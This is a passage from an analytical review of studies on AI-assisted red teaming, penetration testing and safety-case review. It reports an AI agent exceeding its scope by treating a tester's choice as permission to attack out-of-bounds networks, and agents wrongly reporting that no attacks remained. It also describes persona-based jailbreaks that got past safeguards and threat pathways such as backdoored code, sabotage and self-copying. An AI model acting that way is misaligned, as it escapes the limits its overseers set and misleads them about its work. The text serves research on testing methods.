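No independent judge checked the successes. Each student decided whether the chatbot had failed, and another model, GPT-5.2, then extracted that verdict from the student's notes and report. In the assisted session, the student had already seen the detector's output, and the report was usually an AI draft.

The wording of the drafts may have inflated the success rate. The report generator was instructed to name the failure mode that the chatbot had violated, and GPT-5.2 was instructed to treat a statement that the chatbot "violates" a failure mode as a sign that the student considered the attack successful. A student who submitted a draft without reading it closely could therefore have recorded a success without deciding that the attack had worked. Students' reports had a median length of 16 words without AI help and 52 words in the assisted session.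 Some unassisted students may have missed a failure or described it too briefly for GPT-5.2 to recognise.

Other figures from the experiment also raise doubts about the verdicts. The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted probes, and students recorded the same failure type in 264 of those. Yet GPT-5.2 counted only 51 successes, while students rated 133 assisted probes as high or critical severity. Without AI, they gave those ratings to 35 probes, of which at most 11 had succeeded. Many students may have accepted a label without asking whether the chatbot had done anything wrong.

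The drafts can't have determined the outcome of every case, or GPT-5.2 would have counted many more successes. But the size of the improvement, from 4.0% to 14.2%, is uncertain. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, to distinguish the effect of better attacks from that of more lenient marking.

The detector could also narrow what people found in a conversation, because its instructions made it choose a single dominant failure type. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous supplement and also invented a clinical trial to support it, the detector would name one of these failures and the student might not look for the other. Similarly, the developers who started from ChatGPT's code review found few planted faults that it hadn't named. Some students said the detector caught failures they would have missed, while others complained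 that it raised false alarms.

### Three aids and two orders

All three aids were on together, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the attack ideas. They probably explain much of the increase in strategies, since a detector that reads finished conversations is unlikely to prompt someone to try a fake credential. But the report generator may have freed the time for extra probes, and the detector may have changed what counted as success. Testing one aid at a time would separate these effects.

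Alternating the order of the sessions balances out ordinary practice, because about half the students have each session second, but it doesn't balance out what they remember from the suggestions. The 36 students who began with AI help had seen the generator's ideas before they worked alone, while the 35 who began alone had not.

This could distort the comparison in either direction. If those 36 students reused what they had learned, they would have searched more widely in the unaided session, and the experiment would understate the benefit of AI help. If they had fixated on the suggestions, they would have searched more narrowly when working alone, and that harm would look like a benefit of AI help.

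Comparing only the first sessions would avoid this, because the 35 students who began alone had not yet seen any suggestions. Park and colleagues do not report results by order. They also do not report how widely students who had suggestions first searched in their unaided second session, compared with students who started unaided. That comparison would directly test whether suggestions have a lasting effect.

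### Copying a style or learning a technique

Students could ignore the generator, and 21 did. Another 33 sent only its suggestions, and 17 mixed its suggestions with their own probes. The range of strategies those 33 covered was largely the range the generator offered.

In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the generator helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, and ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective. Six described being anchored by the suggestions. One said they began writing prompts in a similar style after using a few of the AI's, and another wondered whether seeing examples early had constrained their thinking. Six is a small share of 71, but the true number could be higher, because the survey asked general questions about what had been useful and people often don't notice that they are copying.

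One student found the suggestions helpful when short of ideas and less useful when they already had a clear one. This fits the results on part-list cueing, where cues disrupt people who are already working through what they know. It is also a possible reason to offer suggestions only when someone is stuck. But one comment can't establish either point, and it was about how useful the suggestions were, not whether they narrowed the student's search.

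Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time (17 of 132) in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% (11 of 248) when students worked without AI. The generator's probes succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference between that and the 12.9% for self-written probes in the same session could be due to chance.

One encouraging explanation is that students learned from the suggestions. One student said that writing their own prompts became easier once they got the hang of it. If so, the attacks may have worked because students copied the style of the suggestions, which is what critics worry about. A student who notices that a false premise worked in a question about melatonin can try one in a question about car seats.

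However, the detector and report generator were also on when students sent their own probes, so the same attack may have had a better chance of counting as a success. The two figures also don't cover the same students, because the 33 who relied entirely on suggestions wrote no probes of their own in the assisted session. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate learning as the cause.

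Feedback was less able to counteract fixation in this experiment than it would be in real red teaming. Students could read each reply, but their version of the tool was built mainly for single messages, so they could seldom follow up on what the chatbot had said. They typically made only three to five attempts per session. Nearly half never saw an attack succeed, so they also had no chance to become attached to a trick that worked.

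### Suggestions that testers did not follow

Experienced testers seem to use suggestions more freely. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 industry practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI. Each participant wrote a short description of a person (a persona), and a model rewrote harmful requests as that person might make them. The tool then suggested further changes to the requests.

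Participants spent about ten minutes rewriting three harmful requests by hand. They spent the next ten using a tool with fixed risk categories and attack styles, then about thirty using personas. All of them said the persona versions took directions they wouldn't have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. One product designer's persona produced a request for a speech against the needs of disabled people, supposedly so that the designer could stop spending time on accessibility. The request got past the model's safeguards.

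Some of the rewritten requests were unrealistic, but participants still found them useful for coming up with ideas. Five participants said the suggestions led them to situations that the suggestions hadn't mentioned. One saw an idea about a persona's technical skill and instead invented a researcher with no technical support and an urgent deadline, and that attack succeeded. Another participant said the suggestions could be useful without being followed exactly.

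This is the best sign so far that a red teamer can use an AI suggestion to think of a different attack. The participant with the urgent researcher persona kept the abstract idea that a persona's circumstances can justify a request, but changed the circumstances. Some of Perttula and Liikkanen's students used design examples in a similar way.

After two rounds of suggestions, however, one participant began adding the same collaborative framing to their own prompts, much like the student who copied the generator's style. The suggestions could widen how people asked for something harmful, but because the researchers supplied the harmful requests that everyone started from, the study offers little evidence about whether suggestions would make people think of other harms.

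Participants who edited the rewritten prompts more tended to have more attacks succeed. The correlation was 0.79 (1 would be perfect), but with 11 people the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.94. Those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer successes. Editing may help, or participants may have kept editing when they were close to a success. If editing helps, that would favour tools that give testers material to work on instead of finished attacks.

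The study can't show that suggestions led anyone to try a wider range of attacks. Deng and colleagues ran the sessions in the same order for everyone, made the persona session three times as long as the others and did not count how many kinds of attack each person tried. By the last session, participants had practised and had already seen another tool's categories. The researchers call for a larger controlled experiment.

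They also tested personas without human testers, by having GPT-4o attack six models, one of which was GPT-4o itself. The results depended on where the variety came from:

| Source of the rewritten attacks | Average success rate | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, no personas | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| One fixed persona, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Newly generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.63 |
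| Newly generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The diversity score is higher when prompts share fewer words. Using a single persona made attacks succeed more often but vary slightly less, because all the prompts shared that persona's concerns. Generating new personas raised both the success rate and the diversity score. If the same holds for suggestions to people, giving each tester a different persona might keep a team's attacks more varied than giving everyone the most successful one. But the score is a crude measure, since two testers can describe the same attack in different words.

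### What ready-made topics did in an earlier study

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives a little evidence about how people search with and without a list of subjects. The study's tool, AdaTest++, let an auditor ask a model for test cases in plain language and sort the results into topics. Six employees of a technology company used it for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-based bias in a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3.

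The first three participants received 13 topics from earlier research, such as age and body type. The researchers reported that these participants "did not engage in open exploration" but picked a topic and searched within it. The others received only two sample failures and began with whatever came to mind. One noticed a children's maths textbook nearby, asked the bot simple arithmetic questions and found that it couldn't answer them reliably.

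| Average per person | Given 13 topics | Given two sample failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| New topics and subtopics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

Finding more failures but fewer new directions is what critics of lists would predict. However, the two groups tested different systems for different problems, and people who already have 13 topics need to create fewer. People rather than an AI also wrote the list, so the comparison shows what a ready-made set of topics can do, but not whether an AI-generated set has a distinct effect. With three people in each group, the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

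Participants who started with open exploration relied on their own experience at first, then increasingly took inspiration from the LLM's suggestions. Across both tasks, the LLM generated most of the failures that people saved. But only two of the 27 topics that participants created overlapped, even though everyone used the same model. This may be because each person told it what to write, though some variety was inevitable because the two tasks were so different.

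Rastogi and colleagues also saw feedback both widen and narrow the search. One participant was looking for a different failure when the bot answered a question by merely restating it. The participant opened a new topic for this behaviour and later found more cases of it.

Participants who suspected a weakness sometimes showed confirmation bias, looking only for evidence that the weakness was real. Two who were testing the bot's arithmetic did not save the questions it got right. One who suspected bias against Mormons asked for biased sentences about them but not for neutral ones, which would have helped show whether the word "Mormon" itself was the problem. A suggested weakness could trigger confirmation bias as easily as one the tester had noticed, and a few early successes might then keep the tester on the same topic.

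### Examples in a red teamer's instructions

Testers may see examples in their instructions before they open any tool. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions on a large scale, but with AI models instead of human attackers. They also reviewed earlier exercises and found that two could test the same system for the same kind of harm but brief their attackers in almost entirely different ways.

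For their simulations, the researchers took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. They rewrote each set for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The physical-harm instructions, for example, named physical harm in general, then loss of life, then step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers used an automated method to refine the prompts against five target models.

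The study ran 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each reply gave real help with the harmful request. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition states what is off limits and may prompt a refusal.

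Whether a version of the instructions had examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, so something else about those originals may explain the difference. The researchers did deliberately vary the level of detail. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to people's autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate. A precise target can help an attacker concentrate, but it can also lead them to the requests a model is most likely to refuse.

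None of these figures measures variety, so we can't tell from the link between examples and success whether the search widened, narrowed or stayed the same.

In the simulations, the harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the model under test. Changing the area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. A low number of failures may therefore reflect which harm the instructions named, and an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms that nobody asked the attackers to seek. Experiments with human attackers, such as the one with penetration testers, are needed to test whether people would follow examples as closely as the models did.

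## Penetration testers with and without a language model

The students who audited the shopping chatbot were mostly beginners with 12 minutes per session, so their results are a poor guide to how skilled people search over a long day with plenty of feedback. Besides their survey, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that case. Forty people with penetration-testing experience each spent eight hours attacking a copy of the same network, and half of them used an AI agent.

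The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair the agent. Each tester received a starting address and was told which networks they were allowed to attack. At first they could reach only an outer zone of public services. They had to break into something before they could reach the office, operations and core networks behind it.

The assisted testers used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs commands, with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All 20 began by giving it the whole task. The agent carried out attacks as well as suggesting them, so the experiment tests much more than exposure to ideas. Testers may have found more because the agent worked faster or could use tools they didn't know.

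Even so, the testers often saw something like an AI-proposed list. The agent would pause, describe the systems and obstacles it had found, and offer possible next steps. Of the testers' 1,131 interventions, 54% were replies to these pauses. In about half of the replies, the tester told the agent what to do next, for example by choosing a target or a method.

### What the testers gained

| Result | With the agent | Without it |
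|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per person (median) | 14 | 2 |
| High or critical findings per person (average) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Systems with at least one finding, per person (average) | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Distinct findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |

The assisted tester made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. The group's total also rose, which is evidence against the view that AI help always shrinks what a group covers. But the total is an imperfect measure of collective coverage. Yu and colleagues counted each combination of system, weak point and result as a finding, so several findings could involve the same kind of attack.

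Most of the difference in systems reached came from whether testers got into the internal networks. Those who did made findings on about eight systems each, whether they had the agent (7.8) or not (8.0), while those who stayed outside averaged fewer than two. The agent helped far more people get in, but there is no sign that it made them explore more widely once inside. This comparison is weak because only three unaided testers got in, and they were probably among the most skilled. An unaided tester also had the highest individual score, weighted by severity.

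Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a human tester. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none on an internal network. It kept working on one web application, much as people in Luchins's water-jar experiment kept using a formula that had worked. When another agent stalled on the same application, its tester sent it to a different one, through which it reached an internal network.

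One run with one model can't establish what agents can do alone. In *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents can now find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. A stronger agent might well have reached the internal networks.

The agent also widened the search beyond the permitted networks. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers, or their agents, tried something out of bounds, compared with two of the 20 unaided testers. In one case the agent proposed an out-of-bounds network, the tester selected it, evidently without checking it against the brief, and the agent treated the selection as permission.

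### The same way in

Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks, 12 first got in through the same web application. Two of the three unaided testers who got in did so through the network's gateway, which directs traffic between its parts. No assisted tester got in that way. Only one assisted tester's agent tried the gateway, after the tester explicitly told it to, and when that failed, the agent got in through the web application.

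If the two gateway entries had fallen at random among the 16 people who got in, both would have belonged to unaided testers about one time in 40. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the pattern was noticed only after the experiment, so the evidence is weaker than if the test had been planned in advance.

The agent may have directed everyone's attention to the web application. It may also have been better at attacking web applications than gateways, which would fit the failed attempt. Feedback could have contributed too, because a tester who has found one way in has good reason to explore inside rather than look for another. This would narrow the search for entry points even if nobody was fixated.

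For the network's owner, the result is the same in each case. The assisted group demonstrated the web application route 12 times but never the gateway route, even with eight hours of feedback. The gateway route is the closest thing in this experiment to an off-list failure.

### How far the findings overlapped

The two groups made 120 different findings between them. Forty-six came from both groups, 58 only from assisted testers and 16 only from unaided ones. Experts rated ten of the 16 findings that the assisted group missed as high severity and one as critical.

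The two groups shared 46 of 120 findings, or 38%. The overlap could not have exceeded 60%, because one group made 104 findings and the other made 62. A low overlap also does not prove that two searches followed different methods. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that when models searched the same code for vulnerabilities twice, the overlap between a model's two runs ranged from 35% to 83%. One model, GLM-5.3, found 127 vulnerabilities in the first run and 115 in the second, and 82 were found in both.

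Overlap within each group is more direct evidence of whether assisted testers became alike. Yu and colleagues removed repeats from each person's reports, so any remaining duplicates came from different people. Multiplying the averages by 20 gives about 306 findings in the assisted group and 112 in the unassisted group.

| Calculated from the published figures | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
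| Valid findings, added up over 20 people | about 306 | about 112 |
| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Reports per distinct finding | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The assisted testers duplicated each other's findings more, but testers who find more will overlap more even if their methods stay as varied as before. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses and two testers each find two of them at random. They will share 0.2 findings on average. If each finds ten, they will share an average of five.

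The same reasoning gives a rough benchmark for the experiment. Yu and colleagues catalogued 128 distinct findings, including eight that only the agent working alone had made. Suppose the network held only those 128 and every tester was equally likely to make any of them. Twenty people with 5.6 findings each would then cover about 76, and 20 people with 15.3 each would cover about 118. Those totals imply 1.5 and 2.6 reports per distinct finding, close to the actual 1.8 and 2.9. Both groups made about 14 fewer distinct findings than the benchmark predicts, so the greater duplication in the assisted group could come almost entirely from its larger number of findings.

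The benchmark depends on how many weaknesses the network had, which nobody knows. If there were 200 rather than 128, the assisted group would have fallen 55 short of the benchmark and the unaided group 25 short, a somewhat larger proportional loss for the assisted group. Some weaknesses are also much easier to find than others. The duplication figures are therefore compatible with some narrowing or with none, and a fair comparison would have to correct for the number of findings.

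The 16 findings that only unaided testers made are open to a similar doubt. On the same assumptions, the assisted group would have missed about five of the unaided group's findings if the network had 128 weaknesses, or about 13 if it had 200. It missed 16, but a group of 20 can easily miss hard-to-find weaknesses, whatever tools it uses.

Professional penetration testers can find very different vulnerabilities when there are many to find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals separately tested a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their 69 valid findings covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities, an average of 1.4 reports each. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

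Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the network, though not in teams with people. The humans and agents missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-access page, which the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, could not operate properly. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. A tool's limits can thus determine which weaknesses its users find, and everyone who relies on the tool shares those limits.

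### Bug hunters who use the same tools

People who look for bugs in public software now often report the same ones. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026. Most were correct. The list also received duplicate reports from different people every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

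Other maintainers also describe duplicate reports. In a mailing-list reply about disclosing AI-found bugs, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives the same explanation for duplicates at curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

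The kernel developers have since built this into their rules. People who find a bug with AI must treat it as public from the start (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). The developers assume that several researchers tend to find such a bug within a day, so keeping it secret would only delay the fix.

More reports would produce more duplicates even if people searched as independently as before, but the increase looks too large for that alone to explain it. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held, previously unknown vulnerabilities each year. That is roughly 0.1% a week, and ten times as much searching might raise it to 1%. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports means that 10% to 20% of reports are duplicates. The comparison is crude, because privately held vulnerabilities may be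 unusually obscure, but it suggests that the shared tools lead people to the same bugs.

Like the assisted testers, these bug hunters get more than ideas from their tools, which often find the bugs for them. We also have no count of how many different bugs they would have found with different tools. Their reports show that people who draw on a common source can make the same discoveries even when they can test whether an attack works. This isn't evidence that the total range of discoveries has shrunk, and it has probably grown, since there are so many more valid reports.

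### When the agent reports that nothing is left

An agent can lead a tester to stop too soon by reporting that it has run out of options. Two of the assisted testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues received such a report. One investigated further and then asked for a broader search, and the agent gained another foothold and got into the internal networks. The other accepted that no workable attacks remained and stopped trying to get further.

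The second tester was probably wrong to stop, because one person's agent was unlikely to have found everything there was to find. Everyone attacked an identical network, and the assisted group together made 104 different findings, while the average member made about 15.

Some agents in the university test also stopped early. One finished in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours, while the human professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. When ARTEMIS declares the work finished, only the current session ends. It then summarises its progress, clears its working memory and starts again. One version of ARTEMIS also switches to a different model at that point, and that version placed second among all the people and agents in the test.

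Repeating the same search often turns up something new. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover 95 real vulnerabilities that AI had already found. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four identical passes. Four passes by the best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and one pass by each of four leading models would be expected to find 68. An agent may therefore report that nothing is left when another run would find more.

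Lin and colleagues investigated why their agent, ARTEMIS, had missed some vulnerabilities. They chose four that people had found and ARTEMIS had not, and gave it hints of varying detail. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it had the technical skill to exploit these weaknesses but had trouble recognising where they were. A tester who knows where else to look can make up for this, but only by continuing to test after the agent reports that it has finished.

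The assisted testers sometimes did this without being stuck. Two asked the agent to reconsider things it had already seen, and it then confirmed an exploitable vulnerability in one case and discovered another service in the other. Across all 20 testers, those who intervened more often tended to make more findings (correlation 0.74). But this doesn't show that intervening caused the success, because an agent that is making progress also gives its tester more to respond to. One of the highest-scoring testers intervened only 27 times.

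## Safety-case reviewers and AI-proposed threats

A safety-case reviewer must judge whether a serious danger remains by reading a developer's argument that its system is safe enough. The reviewer usually has no system to attack, unlike a penetration tester, who can attack the network again if they doubt an agent's report that nothing is left to find. An AI can propose objections and threats, but the reviewer may stop looking for others once they have dealt with those.

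### Attacking the argument and finding what it leaves out

Each narrower claim in a safety case rests on evidence, such as a test result or a design document. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence is enough to support each claim, and why the narrower claims together support the main claim.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read invoices, pay suppliers and answer their emails. The safety case's main claim is that the agent poses no unacceptable risk to the company, and three narrower claims support it. A reviewer asks an AI for defeaters.

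| Claim | Evidence | AI-proposed defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make large payments alone | A person must approve anything over $5,000 | A fraudster could split a large invoice into small ones |
| The agent recognises fake invoices | It rejected 98 of 100 in a test | Every test invoice was in English, but some suppliers write in Portuguese |
| The company would notice a wrong payment | An accountant checks the books every month | The money could be gone within a day |

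All three defeaters are good, and a reviewer working alone might have missed one. But the author thought only about payments. The agent also knows what every supplier charges, and a supplier could email it to ask for a competitor's prices, so the main claim could be false even if all three claims in the table are true.

The reviewer therefore has to attack the steps in the case and also notice threats the case never mentions. The AI's list helps with the first task because it gives a reason to doubt each claim, but it may hinder the second. After an afternoon on split invoices and Portuguese, the reviewer has several serious objections and may feel they have been thorough, even though every objection is about payments.

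An AI could also point out the email threat. One possible defeater is that the narrower claims together don't cover everything the main claim does, but this objection has little force until someone names a missing threat. If the AI names one, the reviewer still has to ask whether there are others.

Some developers state this step as a separate claim. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The argument covers eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself to outside computers. The seventh of its eight main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

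Anthropic spends about two pages on that claim and about nine on the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Page count is a poor guide to how well a claim is supported. The two claims do need different kinds of evidence, though, because a developer can test whether a model can hide what it is doing but can't test a pathway that nobody has thought of.

The limitations section in the same part of the report has four headings: stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, models that detect when they are being tested, and misalignment that appears only in some contexts. None concerns a ninth pathway. A reviewer who started from these headings would have four good ways to attack the stated argument but little help in finding what it omits.

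### AI-written objections and hazards

Safety engineers already use LLMs to write defeaters, or objections, for assurance cases, the broader class of structured arguments that includes safety cases. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as an established use. The task suits a model because the whole argument is written down, so the model can go through it claim by claim and the reviewer can check each objection against the text.

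Missing threats are harder to find that way. Engineers look for them through hazard analysis, a search for the ways a system could cause harm, whose results can inform a safety case. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that a safety case can give high assurance only if someone has searched for hazards systematically. Leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but Mylius found no systematic method described there.

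In Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control action could be unsafe. For every action, they ask what would happen if it didn't occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. For example, if the invoice agent doesn't pay a supplier, the supplier may stop deliveries. The agent could also pay a fraudster, pay before the goods arrive, or continue a monthly payment after the contract ends. The analysts then work out what could cause each of these failures.

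STPA gives analysts a list of questions that they have to answer themselves, including questions about parts of the system they would otherwise have skipped. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This supports the view that a list can widen a search, although we don't know what the same engineers would have found in five months without STPA.

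An AI that answers the questions turns them into a list of suggested hazards. Engineers have a strong reason to want this because the questions multiply quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to harm.

Early attempts were unreliable. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) put 78 questions about three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. Five of six answers about the simplest heater contained useful material, but only 25 of 44 about the most complex did. Models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

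Diemert and Weber described the heater to ChatGPT, named a danger, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C, and added, "There are no more dangerous events". In preliminary trials without that sentence, ChatGPT's answers included other dangers, such as the water freezing in the tank. The researchers wanted the answers to concentrate on the dangers they had named, which was reasonable for their experiment. A reviewer who asks a model to criticise the claims in a safety case may set a similar limit without intending to.

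Diemert and Weber also point out that a wrong answer can be useful if it reveals an assumption missing from the description. A mistaken defeater could help a reviewer in the same way. If a model generates the objection that the invoice agent could email prices to a supplier, and the developer replies that the agent has no access to prices, the reviewer has learned about a safeguard that should have been in the safety case.

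### Whether AI help makes a hazard list more complete

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. Human experts had already published analyses of both, so the researchers could check which of the unsafe control actions in those analyses each method found.

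In the simplest method, people named the system and asked ChatGPT for the whole analysis. ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the experts had missed, but missed some that they had found. In the second, people took ChatGPT through the steps one at a time without questioning its answers. In the third, they studied each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question. Both step-by-step methods produced everything on the experts' lists and more. The third produced the most, but it also took the most time and skill.

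This result favours AI suggestions, but it doesn't show how they affected people's own search. Qi and colleagues took the experts' lists from earlier papers. They did not give similar experts the same extra hours without ChatGPT, and a second look alone might have lengthened the lists. In the third method, the final list combined contributions from people and ChatGPT, so we can't tell how many hazards people thought of independently after reading ChatGPT's answers.

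Qi and colleagues hope that analysts and LLMs can each catch dangers the other would miss. A model can list many dangers from standards and research papers that an analyst might forget, while the analyst knows about new or unusual features of the system under review that the model's training data didn't cover. Together they should miss only the dangers that neither could identify. But this assumes that the analyst still thinks of those unusual features after reading the model's list. If the list draws the analyst's attention to familiar dangers, the two may miss others that the analyst knew enough to find.

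The researchers also compared styles of prompt. They asked ChatGPT for unsafe versions of 38 control actions from the electricity system, using either general advice such as "you are a safety expert" or a template based on STPA. With the template, the share of correct answers was about six percentage points higher, but ChatGPT gave an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In the abstract, the researchers call the template's results "less comprehensive", meaning in comparison with the other prompts, not with human experts.

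If the same tradeoff exists in newer models, a developer who refines a prompt to remove bad suggestions may lose some good ones too. Reviewers might not notice the loss, because a list with no obvious mistakes looks more trustworthy and they could easily assume it is more complete.

The 2025 framework by Raeisdanaei and colleagues gives the model more information. People first define the harms to avoid and draw a diagram of the system. GPT-4o then uses the diagram to list about 50 unsafe control actions or harmful scenarios per request. An engineer rejects the incorrect ones and adds others. The researchers report that the model does these tasks with high accuracy. They also expect it to help engineers overcome confirmation bias, which earlier researchers had blamed for many missed failures.

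Their main test of the suggestions is how many an engineer accepts as valid. This measures accuracy, but not completeness. If an engineer accepted 45 of 50 suggestions, the list would be 90% accurate whether the system had 60 unsafe control actions or 200. Checking 50 suggestions also uses up time the engineer could have spent looking for others, as happened when developers checked ChatGPT's comments on code.

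Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that asking for all 50 at once keeps them diverse, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Deng, Brucks and Toubia found that a model's earlier product ideas tended to influence its later ones, which is a reason to doubt this. The diagram also limits which threats the model can find. If the people who drew the invoice system forgot to include that the agent answers emails, the model has no email action to analyze, and it might fill in every other part of the analysis correctly and still miss the leak of prices.

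### How reviewing a case differs from attacking a system

A reviewer may lose little by relying on an AI's list to attack the steps stated in a safety case. A safety case has a limited number of claims, whereas a chatbot can receive an endless variety of prompts. As models improve, they may find nearly all the weak steps in a written argument, and the reviewer would then be like the developers who received every planted fault.

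The search for missing threats has no such limit, and the reviewer gets no feedback from a target. A red teamer who suspects that an agent will reveal prices can ask it for one, but a reviewer can only ask the developer, who may take days to reply or may never have tested for this. A reviewer working from a document also doesn't see the strange replies that can point a red teamer to a new attack.

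The lack of feedback protects reviewers from getting attached to a trick because it keeps working, which is how people's thinking narrowed in the water-jar experiment. But it also makes some of the more worrying research more relevant to them than to red teamers. People in the design experiments got no feedback either. The fault-tree experiment is closer still, since its participants looked at a diagram of possible causes and judged how much it left out, much as a reviewer does when deciding whether eight pathways are enough. Even experienced mechanics underestimated what was missing.

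Reviewers also start with the developer's list of threats, which could make an AI's list more useful than it would be if they started with none. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people's ideas were more varied when they saw many ideas from ChatGPT than when they saw only other people's ideas. An AI might likewise move a reviewer away from the developer's way of dividing up the problem.

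Whether AI-proposed threats narrow a reviewer's search probably depends on what the AI is given. A model that receives the safety case and a request for objections is likely to follow the case's headings, much as Midjourney drew robots for people whose prompts repeated the brief. A model that receives only a description of the system and its users is more likely to raise a threat the developer never considered. It will also repeat many threats the case already addresses, which the reviewer has to sort through.

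The two kinds of list could therefore have opposite effects on the same reviewer. Researchers could test this directly by removing a known threat from a safety case, as Slovic and colleagues removed branches from the car diagram, and comparing how often reviewers notice the gap with and without an AI's objections.

### Where METR's objections came from

In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

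The review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. At least one objection came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The internal report thus contained grounds for doubting part of Anthropic's argument, but it could not include threats that its writers had overlooked. The reviewers would have had to identify those from their own knowledge.

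Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

METR has drawn on more sources in other reviews. For its March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used outside research, nonpublic evidence from Anthropic and some early results from its own unreleased tests. It also used its own measurements of the model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete. METR had not made those measurements for the review, so Anthropic's argument did not influence what they covered. Reviewers can find concerns in such evidence that the developer's document gives them no reason to look for.

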